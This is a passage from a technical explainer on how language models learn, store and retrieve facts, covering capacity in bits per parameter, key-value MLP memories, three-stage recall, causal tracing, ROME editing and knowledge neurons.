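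A new model with good attention patterns skipped the plateau on the same kind of data, so the plateau can't be entirely due to a model having to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the facts belong to that person. The number of people could still affect how long those patterns take to form.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, because the model could learn from the frequent ones how to use names. However, it learned about the rest more slowly. Changing the mixture during training to shorten the plateau without this slowdown gave better results than any fixed mixture.

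These findings fit the OLMo results. Even the earliest OLMo versions in that experiment had trained on about 170 billion tokens, so they had probably already learned to attend to names and could gain from a single exposure. The earliest 1-billion-parameter version was much less stable than the others, which suggests that smaller models take longer to reach this stage.

### Learning a fact and learning how to retrieve it

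Earlier training also determines which kinds of request can retrieve a new fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these two kinds of learning by training models in two stages. In their main experiments, the model was Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, and the facts were the capitals of invented countries.

In the first stage, one copy of the model trained on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy trained on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms, including questions, dialogue and commands. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. Any difference in how they retrieved the new facts must have come from the first stage.

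Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. When the request was a list item, "- Capital of X:", a format neither had seen in training, the copy trained only on statements scored 0% and the other scored 97.7%. Four times as much training on the new facts did not help the copy trained only on statements. The first stage improved later retrieval even when it used currencies instead of capitals or gave every country the wrong capital, so the model must have learned something from it about the form of a request, apart from the facts.

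The second copy still scored only 16.5% on "X's capital is", and on one longer paraphrase it did worse than the copy trained on statements. In the statement-only models, the words closest to the answer mattered most. Average accuracy across 16 forms rose from 2% when only the final word matched the training sentence to 97% when the final four did. Thirty tokens of unrelated text at the start of the prompt made little difference.

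Jang and colleagues then tested the model's internal vector at the last position before the answer, which they call the context state. When they replaced the list item's context state with one from the statement form, the statement-only model's accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. A context state from a request about a different country worked almost as well. The model had therefore stored the capitals but couldn't retrieve them from the context state that the list form produced.

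They also trained the model on "The capital of X is Y" while shifting the context state, the vector before the answer, towards the one that another form of the sentence would produce. After training, with the shift removed, accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after training with a random shift. This fits the formula for a single update, in which transfer between contexts depends on how similar their vectors are.

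The experiments used artificial facts and short templates. The effect also depends on what a model has already learned about a form. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, answered about 60% of the list requests even after training only on statements. A chatbot trained on millions of questions should fail less often on ordinary forms, although it may still fail on unusual ones.

### Writing facts into a finished model

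Adding a fact to a finished model by further training raises the same problem. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, trained Qwen3-4B on single statements, updating only the output matrices of the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. The statements came from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements, so the model couldn't have learned them beforehand. After one training step, recall was 3%. After 20 passes over the same statement, recall was 100% in the original wording and 50% when the question was rephrased. When the statement was in the prompt instead, recall was 83%.

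A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered 78% of rephrased questions when they had the same plain question-and-answer layout as the training text. With the same weights, it answered only 30% in the chat layout, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt.

The changes also damaged other abilities. After Saka wrote 30 facts into Qwen3-4B one after another, its recall on rephrased questions was only 23%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of this drop came from answers missing the required answer marker, but the score still fell from 86% to 72% under more lenient grading. In Zucchet and colleagues' smaller models, fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted associations in the MLP layers about people the models had already learned about.

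These results come from training a few layers on one repeated wording. Varying the wording, updating more layers and including some of the original training text might all help. But the results do show that perfect recitation of a new sentence is a poor test of whether an update has worked.

One way to protect old facts is to keep new ones in separate weights. In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) made an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each of 150 films in a knowledge graph (a database of triples). They trained each adapter on a list of the film's facts and eight questions, leaving the original model unchanged. On other questions with a single answer, such as who directed the film, accuracy rose from 0.7% to 25.0% with no text about the film in the prompt.

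The gap in the paper's title concerns the choice of adapter. For 30 films, Pulici and colleagues removed the film's own adapter and let the system choose another by similarity. This did not improve on the original model, even when the other film was closely related. This is unsurprising because an adapter for a different film usually doesn't contain the answer. As they point out, looking up the film's title would usually find the right adapter. The result therefore differs from a recall failure within one model, where the weights in use do contain the fact.

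### How many bits a fact carries

The amount of information in a random fact depends on how many answers were possible. If a band's first venue was equally likely to be any of 1,024 clubs, identifying it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. More generally, a fact chosen at random from D equally likely values carries log₂ D bits. If a model gives the right value a probability of p, it has learned

bits learned = log₂ D − log₂(1/p)

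The last term is the model's loss in bits. A model that gives the right club a probability of 0.5 has learned 9 of the 10 bits, and one that gives it 1/1,024 has learned none.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, part 3.3, used this approach to measure how much models can store. Their biographies work as follows:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
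| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Place of work | Fixed by employer | 0.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The model also has to learn which names exist. With 160 million possible names and 10 million people, this adds about log₂ 16 = 4 bits per person. The researchers used each model's loss on names and attributes alone to calculate how many bits it had learned, then divided the total by its number of parameters. They increased the number of people to find the point at which a model was full.

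With 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored a peak of 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. Removing all the MLP layers didn't reduce capacity after 1,000 exposures, but after 100 it reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can therefore store facts too, although models without MLP layers seem to need more repetition.

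At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 16 billion bits of facts, or 2 gigabytes. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, that is an eighth of the model's 16-gigabyte file. If each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the same model would hold about 1 gigabyte.

### Two bits or 3.6 bits per parameter

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a higher estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter, from Morris and colleagues (2025). They measured how much information models memorise about their particular training texts, excluding general patterns that also help with new texts. To find the maximum, they trained models on random sequences of tokens. These have no general patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold 3.6 gigabytes.

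The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model memorised, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes. Learning the sentences around those facts also takes some capacity, but probably not enough to explain the difference. Even when the biographies all used one fixed template, which left less wording to learn, the result was still about 2 bits per parameter.

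The more likely reason is that recalling facts requires more of a model than continuing a random sequence, where it only has to respond to tokens it has seen in that exact order. A model completing a biography has to recognise the person's name and retrieve the right attribute, even though the sentences vary in order and wording. Some of its parameters must therefore support retrieval without adding to the number of bits counted. Neither experiment measured how much capacity this takes up.

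Both figures are upper estimates for real training, where models also read text with few useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk text, capacity for the useful facts after 100 exposures was 20 times lower than without the junk. Even after 1,000 exposures with junk, capacity was 1.3 times lower than after 100 without it. Putting a special token before every useful text cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. A website's name at the start of a page might have a similar effect.

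Real facts are often partly predictable, so a model can store them in fewer bits. If it has already narrowed the venue of Oasis's debut to 16 equally likely places in Manchester, it needs only 4 more bits to store the right one, rather than the 10 it would need if 1,024 venues were equally likely.

Estimates of how large a model must be to store the world's knowledge vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

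Capacity in bits is also a poor guide to whether a model can answer questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a single fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times, capacity was still close to 2 bits per parameter. Training of this kind left the earlier models unable to answer most questions about the same facts.

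## How a model retrieves a fact in one forward pass

A model that answers immediately runs each of its blocks once per token, so it has to find a stored fact and bring it to the last position within a few dozen blocks. For example, if each word in the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" is one token, the model has to predict "German" from the vector at "is", which starts with no information about Merkel or languages. In the simplest account that fits the experiments, MLP layers look up what the model associates with Merkel, and attention then carries the language to the last position.

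### Keys and values in an MLP layer

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treat the first of an MLP layer's two matrices as a list of keys and the second as a list of values:

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the vector entering the layer at one position, kᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th key and value, and f is the non-linear function. In the model they studied, f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The layer scores each key against x and adds each key's value to the residual stream in proportion to its score. Unlike the weights in an attention head, these scores don't have to sum to one.

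The formula leaves out the bias terms, which are constants that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes. A bias can make a memory respond only to a combination of directions. Suppose a key is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "Angela" and one for "Merkel", and the bias is −1. A vector containing only one of these directions scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a vector containing both scores 2 − 1 = 1. If the value is the sum of directions for "German" and "chancellor", the layer adds both attributes for the full name and neither for another Angela.

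For this to work, an attention head must already have copied "Angela" to the position of "Merkel". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes a similar idealised case, in which a head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" and an MLP layer then retrieves "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls".

In a real model, a single memory can respond to several patterns. Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 memories in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they found the 25 training passages that scored highest and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In later layers, they more often concerned meaning, such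 as passages about television shows.

To see what the values contribute, the researchers multiplied each one by the unembedding matrix, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. In the upper layers, the top-ranked token matched the word that followed the key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. The great majority of values still didn't predict that word. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched, perhaps because those layers represent words differently from the output.

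A single input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's overall top token was not the top token of any individual memory. The key-value formula describes the calculation exactly, but that doesn't mean each fact has its own key.

### From the name to the answer in three stages

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall in two next-token models: GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 28 layers and 6 billion. They used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which it completed correctly. Applied to the Merkel prompt, their account has three stages:

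1. Attention gathers the name at its last token, "Merkel", and the early MLP layers add attributes there, such as her country and profession.
2. Attention carries the request, "mother tongue", to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the last position use the request to extract "German" from the vector at "Merkel".

Attention knockout provides evidence that the name's last token matters. It sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that one position receives nothing directly from another. In one experiment, the last position of the prompt could attend to only one token of the name. The prediction usually stayed the same when that token was the name's last, but with any other token, the probability of the right answer typically fell by 50% to 100%.

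To see what the vector at the name's last token contained, they converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary, took the top 50 tokens, and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, with common words removed. The share of matching tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's initial embeddings, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for the ice hockey player Mark Messier included "Jr" and "Clarence" at layer 25, and "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers" at layer 35.

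The early MLP layers supplied most of this information. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position reduced the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88% on average. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

This measure counts associations whether or not they are true. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Thailand" and "Bangkok" alongside "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". The measure also captures little about the attribute needed to complete the prompt. Just before the model extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the name's vector, well outside the top 50.

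Blocking the last position from attending to the words outside the name lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking it from attending to the name lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop in later layers. This order fits the idea that the last position collects the request first and then uses it to retrieve the attribute. So does the experiment by Jang and colleagues, in which a last-position vector taken from a question about a different country still retrieved the right capital.

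The researchers tested the extraction stage by examining what each attention layer added to the last position. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL and 76.7% for GPT-J, the output of at least one attention layer ranked the model's eventual answer first. Since the answer ranked about 1,000th in the name's vector, attention must be selecting it instead of copying whatever is most prominent. When the researchers replaced the name's vectors with versions from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to half, so extraction depends on attributes added to those vectors beforehand.

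These results don't support a strict division in which MLP layers store facts and attention only moves them. In GPT-2 XL, MLP layers also produced the answer at the last position for 31.3% of the prompts. For 30.2% of the extractions by attention, the weights of some head directly linked a token in the name to the answer, such as "iPod" to "Apple". One of the most active heads links "von" to "German" and "Sven" to "Swedish". That head could produce a mother tongue for a person even if the model stores no facts about them, much as BERT may have predicted an Italian composer's birthplace from his name.

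The Merkel prompt puts the request before the name, which complicates the account. When Geva and colleagues analysed prompts of this kind separately, information from the name moved to the last position in the same layers as before, but blocking attention to the request hurt the prediction more, and over a wider range of layers. They attribute this to the prompt's first token, because blocking attention to it usually hurts the prediction whatever the token is. Another possible reason is that "Merkel" can attend to "mother tongue" in this word order, so the early MLP layers could look up the language specifically. The causal mask prevents this in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", where the name comes first. Blocking attention from the last position can't show whether a model does this.

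### Linear maps and sums of separate contributions

If a head gives a fixed amount of attention to the name's last token, its output from that token is a fixed matrix multiplied by the vector there. For a given relation, the step from subject to object might therefore be close to a linear map:

o ≈ W s + b

where s is the subject's vector, o is the vector from which the model predicts the object, and the same W and b serve every subject. For mother tongues, one matrix would turn Merkel's vector into one for "German" and Emmanuel Macron's into one for "French". Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that such maps approximate a model's answers well for some relations but not for others, including some that the model itself answers correctly. The relations that fit support the third stage, since the enriched vector must already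 hold the object in an easily readable form. For the rest, at least one non-linear step must follow, perhaps in the later MLP layers.

Another refinement concerns how the request and the subject combine. In the three-stage account, the last position uses the request to select an attribute of the subject. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai and colleagues argue that factual recall works by adding up contributions. In a simple version of this idea, the words "mother tongue" raise the scores of all languages, and "Merkel" raises the scores of everything linked to her. With invented numbers for five tokens:

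| Token | Added by "mother tongue" | Added by "Merkel" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| French | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spanish | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Berlin | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| chancellor | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only tokens, softmax would give "German" a probability of 32% from the first contribution alone, 31% from the second alone, and 73% from their sum. Neither contribution identifies the answer on its own, but "German" is the only token whose score both of them raise.

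Some of the knockout results are compatible with this. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position of GPT-2 XL from attending to the name, an attention layer still ranked the eventual answer first for 30.2% of the prompts. The request alone may have suggested the answer in these cases. But information about the name could also have reached the last position through other words, a kind of leak the researchers acknowledge.

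Adding separate contributions from the subject and the relation can't explain all recall. Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, but they are better known for two huge concerts at Knebworth in 1996. If "played their first gig at" raised every venue's score equally and "Oasis" raised Knebworth's more than the Boardwalk's, Knebworth would score higher for both the band's first gig and its biggest. To give different answers, some part of the network has to respond to the combination of band and relation. An attention head does this if the relation affects what it reads from the band's name.

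### Reading the lookup neuron by neuron

In the idealised example, one neuron (a single entry in the MLP layer's expanded vector) activates for Angela Merkel, and its value encodes her attributes. If models worked this way, researchers could read stored facts from individual neurons. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues tried and failed to explain at this level how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

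A likely obstacle is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and using each neuron for many features. Beckmann argues that this doesn't undermine the idea of lookup. The second matrix can still map a direction for "Angela Merkel" that is spread over hundreds of neurons to an output that points strongly towards "German" and "chancellor". The association is then between directions, and may not be visible in any single neuron or weight.

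Beckmann also points out that the mathematics doesn't settle whether a layer is recalling anything. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a weighted combination of inputs, which suggests pattern detection. The same output vector is also a sum of stored rows, each scaled by one input, which suggests recall. To distinguish the two in practice, he proposes measuring how far each output feature depends on a single input feature:

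concentration = largest absolute weight / sum of absolute weights

If "German" received weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 from three features, its concentration would be 0.90, which would suggest recall. Ten equal weights would give 0.10, which would suggest that the layer was combining many clues. The measure only makes sense once the superposed features have been separated, and Beckmann proposes it as something to test.

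### How masked diffusion models look up a fact

The three-stage account comes from models with causal attention, where the internal vectors for a name can't include information from words to its right. Masked diffusion models don't have this restriction. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) studied how this affects fact retrieval in two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. It used causal tracing, which removes information from a prompt, then restores internal vectors from a run on the intact prompt to see which ones bring the answer back.

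Earlier studies damaged the prompt by adding random noise to the subject. Guo and colleagues instead replaced the subject with mask tokens, which the models had met throughout training. In the intact run only the object is masked, and in the damaged run both subject and object are. The effect of restoring part of the network is

effect = (p restored − p damaged) / (p intact − p damaged)

where p is the probability of the right answer. If p is 0.80 in the intact run, 0.10 in the damaged run and 0.66 after restoration, the effect is 0.8, meaning that the restored part recovers 80% of the loss.

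In LLaDA-8B, restoring vectors at the subject's positions had by far the greatest effect. The table shows the effects for the first nine layers, numbered 0 to 8.

| Restored part | Effect |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 0.238 |
| MLP in layer 0 | −0.015 |
| MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.781 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLPs in layers 1–8 | 0.943 |
| All of layers 0–8 | 0.936 |

No MLP layer had an effect of more than about 0.03 when restored alone, so the lookup must be spread over several layers. The restored MLP outputs behind the figure of 0.781 come from the intact run, where the attention in layer 0 had already contributed to them, so the figure doesn't show that the MLP layers can produce most of the effect without that attention.

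To find out what the first attention layer contributes, Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend to only one group of tokens at a time. The effect was 0.199, or 84% of this layer's full effect of 0.238, when the subject's tokens could attend only to the words expressing the relation. It was 0.049 when they could attend only to one another, and about zero when they could attend only to the mask. The first attention layer therefore mainly copies the wording of the relation into the subject's position.

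For the Merkel prompt, the vector at "Merkel" would therefore contain both her name and "mother tongue" before the early MLP layers process it. Guo and colleagues call this combined vector the factual access state. In LLaDA-8B, the information then stays mainly at the subject until about layer 24. Between layers 25 and 28 it moves to the masked position, where the last few layers produce the answer.

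The route was similar in Dream-7B, where attention at the subject had its largest effect in layers 0 to 5. When the researchers instead masked the subject in LLaDA-8B and left the object visible, the object's position had the subject's role, with a strong attention effect in layer 0 and most of the MLP effect in layers 0 to 8.

Another experiment supports the claim that the vector combines the name and the relation. Guo and colleagues used the vectors at names in questions to search a collection of facts that covered four relations for each person or thing. When they subtracted what the first attention layer had copied from the relation words, the search still found facts about the right name, but it found the right relation only as often as chance. When they replaced the subtracted part with the contribution from another relation, the search shifted towards that relation.

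### What changes the route

In the next-token account, the subject's name is the key, the MLP layers return many attributes, and the model selects among them later. In the masked diffusion models, the name and relation together form the key, so the MLP layers can return something closer to the requested fact. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) constructs a toy MLP layer that works with combined keys. In a simplified version of the construction, the vectors for subjects, relations and answers all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the non-linear function squares each score. The key for the right answer matches both the subject and the relation, so it scores (1 + 1)² = 4. A key that matches only one of them scores 1. The construction assumes that no two subjects share an answer to the same relation,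 so a wrong answer can get 1 from a key that matches the subject and 1 from a key that matches the relation, for a total of 2, which is less than the right answer's 4.

Combined keys make selection easier but make the lookup depend on wording. "Mother tongue" and "native language" put different vectors into the name's position, and if these differ too much, the MLP layers may retrieve the fact for one wording but not the other. A key made only from the name avoids this problem during lookup, though a next-token model can still fail later if the last position doesn't represent the request well.

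The two kinds of model differ less when the prompt mentions the relation before the name, as the Merkel prompt does, because a next-token model can then also combine "mother tongue" with "Merkel" at the name's position. They differ clearly on prompts such as "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", where only the masked diffusion model can bring the relation into the name's position. The first layer also matters in GPT-2 XL. When Geva and colleagues replaced the vectors outside the name with their initial embeddings, the extraction rate was 5%, compared with 59% when they used vectors from after the first layer.

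These results don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the two kinds of model also differ in attention direction, size, training data and the methods researchers used to study them. Guo and colleagues rely on earlier work for the next-token route. A cleaner comparison would train the same network on the same text with each objective, keep the attention pattern constant where possible, and trace both versions in the same way. Until then, bidirectional attention is the more direct explanation, because it lets the model's representation of a name include information from the words after it. Masked-token training then encourages the model to use that ability from either side of a fact.

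### How far the stages hold in newer open models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and the way they retrieve facts may not be typical of later next-token models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families by intervening separately on attention and MLP layers. In GPT-type models, early MLP layers played a key role, as in the three-stage account. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, factual associations were concentrated more in attention layers than in MLP layers. Both families use causal attention and next-token prediction, so the training objective alone doesn't determine which layers contribute most to recall.

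In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the later part of retrieval, from the request to the answer. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and recorded the vector at the last position after each layer. They wanted to separate information about which country the question named from information about which continent that country is in.

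First they averaged the vectors for six countries, two each from Africa, Asia and Europe, to find the directions that distinguish the continents. For a pair such as Kenya and China, they then took the difference between the two countries' vectors and removed the part along the continent directions. They also removed a direction associated with choosing between items listed in a prompt. What remained, scaled to length 1, is a direction r for the requested country. If a is the vector's position along r, measured from the midpoint between the two countries, the researchers could reverse the request with

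h reversed = h − 2a r

Here h is the original vector. The experiment compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length, to check that it didn't come from disruption alone, and tested the method on other countries and question wordings.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the request direction grew stronger in layers where reversing it did not yet affect the model's later information about the continent. Reversing it began to have an effect in layers where the continent information was still forming. This supports a gradual version of the three-stage account, in which the request guides retrieval over several layers instead of extracting a finished attribute in one step.

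Wei and colleagues also tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on prompts that named two countries and asked about the first or the second. In Gemma, the effects of the request and the retrieved content partly overlapped in the middle layers. In Llama, the researchers found no sustained period of influence from the request that met their criteria. Llama may retrieve facts differently, or the direction they measured may have captured too little of the request.

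In averages over fixed groups of layers, the answer depended less on the general "first or second country" direction later in the network, but still depended on the retrieved content. In Qwen, the request still had some effect after the model had retrieved the answer, since the direction for a specific pair of countries still affected the answer in late layers.

This experiment tests only part of the older account. It changes the vector at the end of the question, so it can't show whether MLP layers had first added attributes at the country's name. The questions also have few possible answers, and the main analysis compares the probabilities of two of them instead of letting the model answer freely. Retrieving a debut venue, which has hundreds of plausible alternatives, could require a more selective step than retrieving a continent.

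## Whether a fact has a location in the network

The three-stage account of retrieval gives a central role to the MLP layers at a subject's last token, which suggests that a model keeps its facts in the weights of those layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made the best-known case for this. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After damage to the prompt has cost the model the right answer, restoring certain internal vectors brings the answer back.
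2. Rewriting the weights that produce those vectors changes the answer.
3. Therefore, those weights store the fact.

Experiments support both premises, but those premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, because "location" can mean three things. Calling a layer the location of a fact can mean that rewriting the layer's weights is enough to change the model's answer. It can also mean that the model can't give the answer without the layer's computation, or that the layer's weights hold the information that links Oasis to the Boardwalk rather than to some other club.

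A layer can hold a fact without being necessary for recalling it, and editing a layer can change the model's answer even if that layer never held the fact. Suppose layers 10 and 11 each add 3 to the score of "Boardwalk" when the prompt asks where Oasis played their first gig, and "Haçienda" gets a score of 2 from elsewhere in the network. Both layers hold the fact, but neither is necessary, because "Boardwalk" still wins by 3 to 2 if one of them stops working. Layer 20 contains nothing about venues, but an engineer could rewrite its weights to add 5 to "Haçienda", which would then win by 7 to 6. An early layer that only combines "Angela" with "Merkel" may be necessary for recalling every fact about her without holding any of them.

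### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues tested the first premise with causal tracing, the method that Guo and colleagues later applied to masked diffusion models. It compares three runs on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record the vector at every token after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
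3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace one vector with its clean version. Later layers then compute as usual from this mixture.

The effect of restoring a vector is how much the right answer's probability rises compared with the corrupted run. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows which vectors matter.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the prediction is computed from there.

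Restoring the vector at the name might help only because it identifies the building, with the fact entering later. Meng and colleagues therefore tested the MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single MLP or attention output usually did little, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They also restored early vectors at that token while keeping the later MLP outputs there corrupted. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not produce this pattern. The name's vector therefore has to pass through the middle MLP layers before it can supply the answer.

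These are averages, and individual facts can differ. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric.

### ROME: writing one key-value pair into a layer

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test the second premise. ROME changes one fact by changing one matrix. It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a linear associative memory. The key is the whole list of neuron activations that enters the matrix, and the value is the vector that comes out.

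Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that training has made W the best least-squares fit to WK ≈ V, which means that

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ must return a new value v for a key k, while keeping the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible. The standard method for such a problem is to look for the stationary point of

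½ ‖ŴK − V‖² − λᵀ(Ŵk − v)

where the vector λ enforces the requirement that Ŵk = v. Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + λ kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W) C = λkᵀ, so

Ŵ = W + λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k and using Ŵk = v then fixes λ:

λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

The change to W is a single outer product, which is what "rank one" means. It alters the output for any other key k′ by

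(v − Wk) × (kᵀ C⁻¹ k′) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

The matrix C shifts the disturbance away from directions that many stored keys use. Suppose the memory already contains the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once, and the new key is (1, 1). C is then diagonal, with entries 4 and 1. The edit changes the output for (1, 0) by 0.2 times as much as the output for the new key, and the output for (0, 1) by 0.8 times as much. An ordinary outer product of the kind Hebb's rule adds would change both by 0.5 times as much. The total squared disturbance over the five stored keys is 0.80 with ROME and 1.25 with the ordinary outer product.

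The researchers estimate C from Wikipedia text. To get the key, they place 50 short random openings before the subject and average the activations at the subject's last token. To get the value, they use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model predict the new object, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. The key identifies only the subject, so the value must encode both the relation and the object.

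Meng and colleagues compiled the CounterFact dataset to test ROME. After edits to GPT-2 XL, the new object was more probable than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the old object remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer reached 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects. When ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model then credited him with the first vaccine, while its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed the same.

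Across the tokens and layers tested, edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the layers identified by tracing. This match connects the two premises, but it is between averages over many facts.

### Tracing results and the best layer to edit

If tracing shows where each fact is, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing places that particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, editing each at nine of the model's 28 layers. They measured success by

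rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new object. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its default, and more than 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Yet tracing placed many of the facts well away from the default layer, for example in layers 16 to 20.

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

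These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at nearly every layer. When almost all edits succeed, there is little variation for tracing to predict, and much of it probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But the mismatch persisted across four editing methods and several other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. The clearest positive relationship came from a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, but tracing still added only about 3 points.

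Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers have contributed, as the rewritten layer 20 does in the invented example. Their results weaken the argument for location because they support its second premise too broadly. If rewriting almost any layer changes the answer, success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. Tracing may still show which vectors carry the fact during a forward pass, but that is a separate question from where to edit. Hase and colleagues tested only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, so larger models could behave differently.

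### Knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues argued for a much narrower location: two to five "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers for each fact. To find them, they raised a neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal level and added up how sensitive the answer's probability was to that neuron at each step. They kept the neurons that scored highly on many prompts for the same fact. Setting these neurons to zero made the right answer less likely and left other tokens largely unaffected.

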